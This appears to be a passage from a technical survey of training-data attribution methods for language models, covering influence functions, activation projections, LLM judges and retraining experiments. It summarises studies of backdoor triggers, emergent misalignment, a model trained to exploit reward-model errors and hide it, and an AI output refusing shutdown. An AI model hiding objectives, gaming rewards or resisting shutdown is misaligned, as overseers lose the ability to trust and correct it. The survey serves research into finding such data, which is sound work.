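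Bae and colleagues named the quantity that the damped formula does approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, converged or not, the PBRF is

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction on example $i$ has moved from its current prediction. With a negative $\varepsilon$, the model gets worse at $z$ while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is the exact influence on this quantity and not merely an approximation.

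An influence score therefore describes a small adjustment to one existing model, so it is more useful for explaining that model or finding mislabelled examples than for choosing what to delete before the next training run. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss cases where training reorganises a model's internal computation. They validated EK-FAC against the PBRF, not against retraining. In their tests on small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both matched it better than the product of gradients without curvature.

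### Methods that follow the training run

The influence function uses only the final parameters, but an example acts on the model at particular moments in training. TracIn takes these moments into account. A training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes $f$ by about $-\eta \nabla f^\top \nabla L(z)$, so TracIn adds up this product over saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_k \eta_k \nabla f(\theta_k)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_k).$$

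TracIn needs several checkpoints and a gradient for every example at each one, but no Hessian. Adding up the scores can hide a reversal. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one sample on another can change sign during training and can peak sharply as the model enters a new stage of learning. They predicted these changes mathematically and confirmed them in a toy model that gradually learns a hierarchy of meanings. In language models, changes in influence between tokens coincided with known stages of development. If an example contributes +3 at one checkpoint and −3 at a later one, its TracIn total is zero, while a score from the final checkpoint alone could make it look as if it only worked against the behaviour. The scores from each checkpoint are therefore worth comparing before they are added up.

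TracIn also treats each push as if it lasted until the end of training. Later examples can in fact undo it. Unrolled differentiation follows what happens to the push by calculating $r_t$, the response of the parameters at step $t$ to a small extra weight on $z$:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch of $B$ examples and $\delta_t$ is 1 if $z$ is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ shrinks earlier pushes in directions of steep curvature and preserves them in flat ones. The result reflects the order of the data and the changing size of the steps, but the investigator has to follow the whole run again for each example or store every intermediate state.

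Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, introduced a cheaper version called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, so that a handful of checkpoints is enough. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps of size $\eta$ multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

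instead of $1/\sigma$. For the two curvatures in the small model above, with $\eta K = 5$, the multipliers are 1.23 and 3.16, compared with 1.25 and 5 for a fully trained model. Short training thus has little effect where the curvature is steep and limits the movement where it is shallow. Damping of $\lambda = 1/(\eta K) = 0.2$ does roughly the same, with multipliers of 1 and 2.5. The influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping constant, otherwise a technical convenience, can represent the length of training.

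Segments are useful when an investigator suspects that data from an earlier training stage caused a behaviour, such as SFT examples in a model that later went through DPO. SOURCE multiplies an example's effect at the end of its own segment by a factor for how much of that effect survives the next segment. In experiments on regression and on classifying images and text, it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did. The models in those experiments were far smaller than current language models, and *LoRIF* rates this family of methods as accurate but hard to scale.

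Unrolling follows a single training run, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the result of training as random. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of results with and without it. This difference can be measured by comparing averages or variances, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. On images of handwritten digits, they used unrolling to find training examples predicted to change the variance a lot but the average very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, unrolling approaches the influence function as training gets longer, even if the loss has more than one minimum. The influence function can therefore approximate how an example shifts the distribution of models that training might produce, but seeing the spread of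 that distribution still requires training several models.

Bayesian influence functions use a different distribution, one of slightly altered copies of a single trained model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, add noise to training steps taken near the final parameters, and record $f$ and each example's loss as the parameters wander. The score is the negative covariance of the two:

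$$I_f^{\text{Bayes}}(z) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\theta), L(z, \theta)\big).$$

If $f$ tends to be high where the model predicts $z$ well, the score is positive. For a quadratic loss and a linear target, the score equals the classical formula up to a constant factor, but it requires no matrix inverse and works even when the Hessian has none. According to the 2025 preprint of the same work, the method matches the best classical approximations and scales better with model size. Its main advantage is for small, targeted questions, because it avoids the large initial computation needed to fit the curvature. In their presentation of the work, Kreer and colleagues put its practical limits at models of about three billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data, and listed the choice of sampling settings as an open problem.

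### Smaller and rescaled gradients

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) calculate in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that a single gradient for a model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. At that size, storing one for each of the OLMo 2 preference pairs would take about six petabytes. Without stored gradients, an investigator has to recompute them all whenever the target function changes.

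TRAK reduces the storage by random projection. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the products between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from these shorter vectors. Two later methods, LoGRA and TrackStar, project the rows and columns of each weight matrix's gradient separately, which keeps the random matrices small. Keeping more numbers per gradient makes the scores more accurate, but the size of the curvature matrix grows with the square of that count. *LoRIF* eases this trade-off by storing each projected gradient as the product of two thin matrices. On GPT2-small, it scored 233,000 training examples against 1,000 test outputs in 7 seconds, while LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. The paper also applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters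 and 3.8 million training examples.

Heo and colleagues compress the gradients further. They use EK-FAC's directions and the stored gradients to choose the most informative coordinates, then keep only the sign of each coordinate and a few shared scales. This gave competitive results on OLMo 2 SFT models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using less than 16 kilobytes per example. At that size, all the preference pairs would take up about six gigabytes. On GPT-2, the compressed gradients predicted the results of retraining better than rival methods that used 16 times the space. For the OLMo 2 models, Heo and colleagues checked only how well the compressed scores reproduced those of uncompressed EK-FAC, which would not detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

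LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, reduces the number of gradient values by computing gradients only for low-rank adapters. These are pairs of thin matrices added to the model and trained while its own weights stay fixed. LESS then randomly projects the gradients and sums over checkpoints, adjusting for the commonly used Adam optimizer. Adapters are a natural choice if the original fine-tuning used them too, but if the developer changed all the weights, adapter gradients describe a somewhat different training run.

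Other methods rescale the scores, because examples with unusually large gradients can rank near the top for almost any target function. GAS, a renormalised form of TracIn, prevents this by dividing each gradient by its length at every checkpoint before taking dot products and summing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) normalises EK-FAC scores for the same reason. Normalised scores no longer estimate $\Delta$, because two examples whose gradients point in the same direction get the same score even if one gradient is ten times as long. They can be used to choose which examples to inspect first, but not to predict how much removing those examples will reduce the behaviour.

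### Accuracy on language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For most of their target outputs, the highest influence scores followed a power law, in which a few sequences score far above the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. That is still a large set, since 1% of even five million sequences is 50,000. Individual scores were also low. A score of 1 would mean that a second copy of the sequence makes the whole output about 2.7 times as likely, and no sequence scored that high for any of the eight outputs Grosse and colleagues plotted. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary by the company where much of the work was done, concludes that the models were not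 reciting individual training examples.

The kind of influence changed with model size. For example, one output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared phrases with the output, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. These patterns in the influence scores are plausible, but they have not been confirmed by retraining.

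Li, Zhao and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with about seven billion parameters on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the top-ranked training example for a harmful response was one of the 20. The harmful examples were responsible as a group, since Llama 2 complied with 90.48% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and 0.48% after training on only harmless data.

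| Top-ranked example is harmful (Llama 2) | 20 of 40 examples | 20 of 80 | 20 of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Product of gradients | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf, a fast approximation for adapters | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

With 250 examples, two of the gradient methods did far worse than chance. Random error would not produce that result, so something about certain harmless examples, perhaps large gradients, must have consistently raised their scores. But the methods succeeded at least 94% of the time when the task was to match arithmetic problems with training problems of the same type.

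Li and colleagues blame errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and, most fundamentally, that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. The last objection is weaker than it seems, because the formula projects the parameter change onto $\nabla f$ and so ignores any movement that doesn't change the target. There is still a gap between a smooth target, such as the probability of one response, and the behaviour it represents. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC, and their measure of success assumes that harmful examples should rank first individually. If 20 similar examples can replace one another, removing any one of them may have little effect, though that would not explain why unrelated examples score higher.

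Results on factual knowledge are also mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding documents that state a fact. In other experiments, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact were among EK-FAC's top 500 only 30–55% of the time. These tests score methods on finding documents that corroborate a fact, so gradient methods may score lower partly because they find documents that contributed to the model's output instead.

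In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by measuring an effect on the model. They took one training step on the ten top-ranked examples and recorded how much the probability of the output changed. On a small model trained on Wikipedia summaries, the change was 8.9% for TrackStar, 8.8% for random examples and 57.0% for BM25, a keyword search method. However, they ran TrackStar without its correction for the kind of query, and a single step on text that repeats the output's words may favour keyword search.

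Their own method, which reverses the calculation, achieved 77.7%. They briefly train one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then rank the training examples by how much their losses differ between the two copies. The reversal is justified because swapping the output and the training example in the influence function does not change the size of the score. The method needs only the training examples' losses, not their gradients. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on four passages in the style of literary texts. When they retrained the model without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples, the loss on the passages rose more than when they removed the examples chosen by the other methods.

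Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to establish which sentences a model had learned a property from, then tested whether gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC ranked those sentences highly. They trained pairs of GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the full corpus, and the other on the corpus without the sentences that carried a chosen property, such as a fact or the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model learned the property, its source was among the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always carry the property itself, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. The design works only for properties that particular sentences carry, so it could not cover behaviour that a model learns from a combination of examples.

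## Scoring each example by activations or by reading it

Investigators who trace a single harmful answer with gradient scores often get back training examples that share its wording or layout, whether or not those examples have anything to do with the harm. The structure of the gradient explains why. As in EK-FAC, each token's gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the incoming activation $a$ and the output gradient $\delta$. Without a curvature correction, the score of a training example $z$ for a query $q$ adds up one term for every pair of tokens in the two texts:

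$$\nabla L(q)^\top \nabla L(z) = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} \left(a^q_s \cdot a^z_t\right)\left(\delta^q_s \cdot \delta^z_t\right).$$

A term is large when the two tokens come from similar contexts and need similar corrections, as tokens in identical phrases do. Whether the model complies may depend on a few tokens at the start of a long answer, while subject, phrasing and layout affect every token in it.

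Such a score can still be accurate, since examples with the same phrases may well raise the probability of that one answer most. In that case, the problem is the choice of target.

An example's format can affect its gradient even more than its subject does. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data. They compared plain gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between questions from different benchmarks in the same kind of format, and about 0 between questions from the same benchmark in different kinds of format. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the fine-tuning data that LESS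 selected for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the candidate pool. Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores, but they dispute that similar gradients indicate similar skills.

Sindlinger and colleagues saw a related pattern with facts that link two names, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten contained only one of the names, and 19% contained both. They also tried subtracting each example's score for a nearly identical wrong sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself" for "The boy hurt himself", to cancel out the shared words. The subtraction was essential for sentences of this type, but in the largest model at most 30% of the top-ranked examples contained the construction. A keyword search found it every time.

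A target that compares compliance with refusal over many varied prompts similarly removes part of the influence of wording. Activation methods go further by measuring the behaviour in the model's representation of a text.

### Projecting examples onto a trait

These methods assume that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. To find the direction for flattery, for example, researchers average the activations over flattering responses and subtract the average over plain ones. Averaging mostly removes the effect of each response's particular wording. Chen and colleagues called such directions persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector can serve as a probe, which is a simple classifier or direction fitted to activations to detect a trait or concept.

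Let $v$ be the direction, $x$ and $y$ a training prompt and its response, and $y'$ the answer that the model would give to $x$ before training. Let $\bar a(x, y)$ be the average activation over the response tokens at a chosen layer. Chen and colleagues' projection difference is

$$\text{PD}(x, y) = v^\top\left[\bar a(x, y) - \bar a(x, y')\right].$$

Suppose two training responses both have a projection of 3 onto the flattery direction. If the model's own answer to the first prompt also has a projection of 3, imitating the training response adds no flattery, and the score is 0. If its own answer to the second prompt has a projection of −1, the score is 4. The disadvantage is that the model has to write an answer to every training prompt.

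Preference data already contains an alternative to each accepted response, so the model has nothing to write. For a pair $d$ with prompt $p_d$, accepted response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, Xiao and Aranguri define a datapoint vector. For a test prompt $p$ that the SFT model answers with $r_0$ and the DPO model with $r_1$, they define a behaviour-change vector:

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-), \qquad v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0).$$

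The score is the cosine between the two:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}} \rVert \, \lVert v_d \rVert}.$$

The SFT model computes these activations, even for text that the DPO model wrote. A positive score means the pair pushes the model towards the new behaviour, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from it. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour-change vectors of 150 prompts and used layer 20 because adding the vector there was among the most effective ways to make the SFT model comply with harmful requests. Like normalised gradients, the cosine does not depend on vector length, so a pair whose responses barely differ can score as high as one whose responses differ greatly.

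### Representation gradients

RepT, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced, combines an activation with a gradient. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the parameters, which shows how the model's representation would have to change to make the response more likely. Each example gets a signature of two vectors joined end to end:

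$$h(z) = \left[\,H_{\text{last}}(z)\,;\; g_{\text{first}}(z)\,\right].$$

$H_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and $g_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine between the signatures of the training example and the test example. RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if none stands out. It can also find the responsible words within a high-scoring example. To do this, it scales every token's gradient to the same length, sums the scaled gradients over the test response, and takes the product of that sum with each training token's scaled gradient.

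In RepT's main tests, Li and colleagues added a small set of harmful examples to a large set of harmless ones and checked whether RepT ranked the harmful ones first. For Llama 2, 99.6% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS, the next best method. In a second test, where a trigger in the prompt set off the bad behaviour, RepT reached at least 99.9% on all three models, while no gradient method exceeded 10%.

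RepT's high precision on planted data may come partly from sorting examples by type of prompt. The signature includes the prompt's activation, which might be enough to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. These tests show that RepT finds the planted kind of example, but not that the examples it ranks highest affected the model more than others of that kind.

### From Concept Influence to a simple projection

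Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, keep the influence function but change its target. They replace the log-probability of an answer with the strength of a concept in the model's activations, $f(\theta) = v^\top a(q; \theta)$, where $q$ is a test prompt with a response that shows the trait. The score becomes

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\left(v^\top a(q)\right)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

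It estimates how much more strongly the model would represent the concept on $q$ if $z$ had more weight in training. The direction $v$ can be a persona vector or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

The cheaper projections follow from this formula in four steps. The first treats the curvature as equal in all directions, so $H^{-1}$ disappears. The second uses the chain rule. Let the Jacobians $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the matrices that describe how the activations on $q$ and $z$ change with the parameters. Then $\nabla_\theta(v^\top a(q)) = J_q^\top v$. Only parameters up to the chosen layer affect $a$, and for those, $\nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$. Together these give

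$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_q J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

The product $J_q J_z^\top$ converts a push on the activations for the training example into a movement of the activations for the test text. The third step replaces this product with the identity matrix:

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

The formula no longer includes the test text, which amounts to assuming that training on a wrong sum changes the model's activations as much on a question about revenge as on another sum.

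The negative gradient $-\nabla_a L(z)$ points towards activations that would make the training response more likely. In the fourth step, Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the activations for the training response minus those for the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference. This last step rests more on intuition than on derivation. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter, $v^\top \bar a(x, y)$, which is high for any text that expresses the trait, even if the model would already have written something similar.

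| Method | What it leaves out | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | Nothing, but its target is an answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Nothing | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Curvature and Jacobians | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Curvature, Jacobians and the model's own answer | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as an influence function, and the projection difference is about 8 times as fast. The real gap is larger because the times for the two gradient methods don't include fitting the inverse Hessian.

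### Filtering and retraining with Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions backed by invented statistics, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They fine-tuned adapters for one pass through the data, and an LLM judge scored each model from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used the fine-tuned model's five worst responses as queries, then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and retrained.

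Concept Influence worked best for evil in Qwen on all four datasets. Training on the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave a score of about 1, while training on the selected examples gave about 10. The harmful examples therefore did not all contribute equally, and the rankings partly identified which ones contributed more.

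The advantage of Concept Influence was less consistent elsewhere. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this was because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answers picked out the examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama, the vector filter often did well, and ordinary influence functions were worse than the methods based on $v$. Insecure code did not misalign Llama, so there was no misalignment to trace in that case.

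The projections failed most clearly on the GSM8K mistakes. In some tests the vector filter could not find the bad examples at all, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. The model's activations on a wrong sum do not show the evil trait, which appears only later, on other prompts. The discarded Jacobians describe this transfer from one kind of text to another. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods when the training data differs greatly from the prompts that bring out the behaviour, and projections when the two are close.

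Kowal and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to sort the influential examples by topic. One query was an answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions favoured topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favoured oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. When they removed whole topics instead of single examples, removing those selected by Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score.

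An investigator can find a direction $v$ without first suspecting a particular trait. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to give hostile responses to a trigger. They compared the model's features before and after training and used the new ones as targets. Without information about the trigger, the method ranked the planted examples well above the rest, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946 (1 is perfect).

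For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations written by people, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on only the 5% of examples this filter rated safest scored 67 for instructions and 0.8 for evil. Evil scores generally rose with the amount of data, so some of the improvement may have come from using less. A difference of 1.5 points out of 100 is also small, but being able to discard 95% of the data without losing measured ability matters in practice.

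### Reading as a scoring method

An investigator can also rank examples by what they contain, without looking inside the model. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes BM25, the usual form of keyword search, which scores an example by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 suits behaviours that involve distinctive words, such as GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins. Semantic search compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of whole texts, so it can find paraphrases.

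An LLM judge can look for more abstract properties. Xiao and Aranguri had one rate the toxicity of both responses in every OLMo 2 preference pair, then ranked the pairs by the accepted response's rating minus the rejected one's. This targets pairs that reward toxicity, whereas rating only the accepted response would also flag pairs in which both responses are toxic. Judging all the pairs cost about $500, compared with $320 for LESS and $30 for the activation method. The rubric has to state what the investigator suspects, and adding detail to it doesn't always help. Rating both toxicity and instruction-following generally worked less well than rating toxicity alone, although harmful compliance in OLMo 2 involves both.

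People can find connections that no rubric specifies. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested this in a game. One team trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 errors made by reward models, which score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that this second step had not rewarded. Four other teams, who did not know how the model had been trained, tried to discover its objective. The three with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth did not.

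The data helped because the documents stated the errors openly, so a team that found the documents could connect habits that otherwise seemed unrelated. For the five errors left out of the second step, searching for examples that demonstrate the behaviour would have been the wrong approach, because the behaviour came from a description of it.

Four teams are too few to measure how much the data helped, and the teams also had different access to the model. According to Anthropic, the data the teams received was a representative sample, which could leave out the source of a rarer behaviour. Data access is not always necessary, since automated investigators have now found the cause of this model's misalignment with a tool that translates activations into text. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model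 with its datasets, so others can test attribution methods on the same problem.

### What reading misses

Reading finds only examples whose content shows some connection to the behaviour. A reader would find nothing wrong with the number sequences that passed misalignment from one model to another. Even when an example is plainly bad, the reader may blame the wrong part of it. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They measured how much fine-tuning raised the likelihood of each word or word piece in the training responses. In Llama, the largest increases tended to fall on expressions of unwarranted certainty more often than on medical terms.

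Masud and Parvez then repeated the fine-tuning but left the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens made no difference. A judge that checked only whether the medical advice was correct would have missed the overconfident tone.

A judge also ranks examples the same way whichever model is trained on them. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, and that which ones do depends on the model.

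Matching content can also mislead, whether found by reading or through activations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced features that control misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. The content match alone would not have shown that the format or the model-written phrasing mattered. The documents may still have helped to form the features during pretraining, which this experiment did not test.

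### Choosing a method

Scoring examples by activations requires access to the model's internals. A company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through an online service usually lacks that access, so it can only read its training data. It could compute the scores on an open model instead, but the examples that matter most in that model may not be the ones that matter most in the company's model.

| Access | Type of behaviour | Method to start with |
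|---|---|---|
| Training text only | Has its own vocabulary | Keyword search |
| Training text only | Easy to describe but not tied to particular words | LLM judge with a rubric |
| Text and activations | Appears on prompts similar to the training data | Vector filter or projection difference |
| Preference pairs and activations | Differs between two checkpoints | Behaviour-change vector |
| Text, activations and gradients | Appears on prompts far from the training data | Concept Influence over several queries |

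Compute matters most when there are many candidates or several behaviours to trace. Once an investigator has stored the activations, scoring a new trait takes only one dot product per example, whereas an LLM judge must reread the whole dataset for each new rubric. Projection can also narrow the candidates for a gradient method, provided the behaviour appears on prompts close to the training data. On a dataset like the GSM8K mistakes, the projection could discard the responsible examples before the gradient method scores them.

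## Testing the suspects by changing the data and retraining

A ranking is a hypothesis that retraining can test. If the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour, a model trained without them should show less of it than a model trained without the same number of random examples. Testing one group takes a few dozen training runs at most, rather than one for every candidate. For a small fine-tune, a run can take less time than the ranking did. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, needed 12 hours on one graphics processor to score about 10,000 examples with EK-FAC on a one-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning that model took about 4 hours.

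### The removal test

The investigator starts from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appeared and repeats the training stage with the original settings, but without the $k$ top-ranked examples. Removing examples also disturbs the order of the rest. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 64,000 examples in batches of 128, for 500 steps. Leaving out 1,600 examples would shorten training by about 12 steps and move most of the others into different batches. Setting the suspects' loss weights to zero avoids this, because every other example keeps its place.

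The random-removal control repeats the procedure with $k$ randomly chosen examples to measure how much of the change comes from training on less data. But a control drawn from the whole dataset can be too weak. If most of the suspects are role-play conversations, removing any $k$ role-play conversations might reduce the behaviour just as much. A second control, with the same sources and similar lengths as the suspects, tests whether the ranking identified anything more specific than source and length.

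It also helps to try several values of $k$. Luo and colleagues used 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples. If the ranking is right, the effect should grow with $k$, though each further example should add less. An effect that appears at 1,600 and vanishes at 3,200 is probably noise.

The investigator should measure the behaviour on prompts not used in the scoring. They should also test general ability, since a model that has become worse at everything may comply less, and compare the result with the control. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.7% to between 36% and 37% after they changed the suspects, but changing random examples lowered it just as much.

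### How many runs a two-point fall requires

Training runs on identical data can differ a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

How much results vary between seeds depends on what is measured. Across the language tasks in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds ranged from about 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with adapters and found that accuracy varied by 7.7 points over three seeds, more than any change to the data or training recipe had produced. Yet all three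 models always reasoned in Greek, as intended. The paper recommends repeating the unmodified run before testing any changes, and an investigator should do this for the behaviour being traced.

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 8% of responses on average after random removal and in 6% after removal of the suspects. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, and $n$ the number of runs in each arm of the comparison. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs roughly

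$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per arm, plus one or two because $s$ is itself an estimate.

| Standard deviation between runs | Chance that two runs on identical data differ by 2 points or more | Runs per arm to detect a fall from 8% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5% | 3 |
| 1 point | 16% | 6 |
| 2 points | 48% | 17 |
| 3 points | 64% | 37 |

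A single pair of runs therefore proves little unless $s$ is very small. Sampling more responses measures each run's rate more precisely but does not reduce $s$. Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired rates have a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment needs 10 pairs instead of 17 runs per arm. Each run in the random arm should remove a different random set, so that the control also covers the variation between sets.

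A full design with three removal sizes has seven arms, one with all the data, three without suspects and three without random examples. Six runs per arm makes 42 runs. Jiao and colleagues used about 24 processor-hours to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with adapters on about 10,000 conversations, so the design would take about 1,000 processor-hours at that scale. If $s$ were 2 points, it would take 119 runs and nearly 2,900 processor-hours. A plan that needs less compute is to try each size with one or two runs and use the remaining runs on the most promising size.

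### Putting the suspects back

Removing the suspects tests whether they were necessary for the behaviour. To test whether they are sufficient, the investigator adds them to data that does not produce the behaviour, and compares the result with adding the same number of random examples. Jiao and colleagues ran a version of this test without the random comparison, adding fewer than 100 unsafe conversations to 10,000 harmless ones. The share of severely harmful answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 62% to 86% with unsafe examples from one collection, but only from 56% to 60% with examples from another. The four-point rise could easily be variation between runs, although two smaller models also showed rises of about five points.

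Training on the suspects alone is a stricter test. Kowal and colleagues' top-ranked examples passed it, because a model trained on them became more "evil" than one trained on everything. But the run can be short, since 1,600 examples fill only about 12 batches of 128. Repeating the examples lengthens the run but gives each one more weight than it had originally. Suspects that fail this test could still be responsible, because they may need the rest of the data to have their effect.

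| | Adding the suspects produces the behaviour | Adding the suspects does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing them ends the behaviour** | Necessary and sufficient under these conditions | Necessary, but dependent on other data |
| **Removing them changes nothing** | Sufficient, but other examples can replace them | No evidence that they were responsible |

If removal merely weakens the behaviour, the suspects contributed to it. All four conclusions apply to one starting checkpoint and one training recipe.

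Evidence is stronger when amplifying a pattern in the data strengthens the behaviour and weakening the pattern reduces it. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts that amplified, weakened or reversed a pattern in how English verbs are used. The model's preference moved by an average of +0.73, −0.43 and −0.29 respectively, compared with +0.03 for the control. The standard deviation over five seeds was at most 0.07, and the preference moved in the predicted direction with every seed. But reversing the pattern had less effect than weakening it, so the response was not proportional to the change in the data.

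### Down-weighting, relabelling and rewriting

Removal sets an example's weight in the loss to zero. Down-weighting sets it between zero and one, which is closer to the tiny change that an influence function assumes, but the effect is smaller. If halving the weight has half the effect of removal, detecting it takes four times as many runs.

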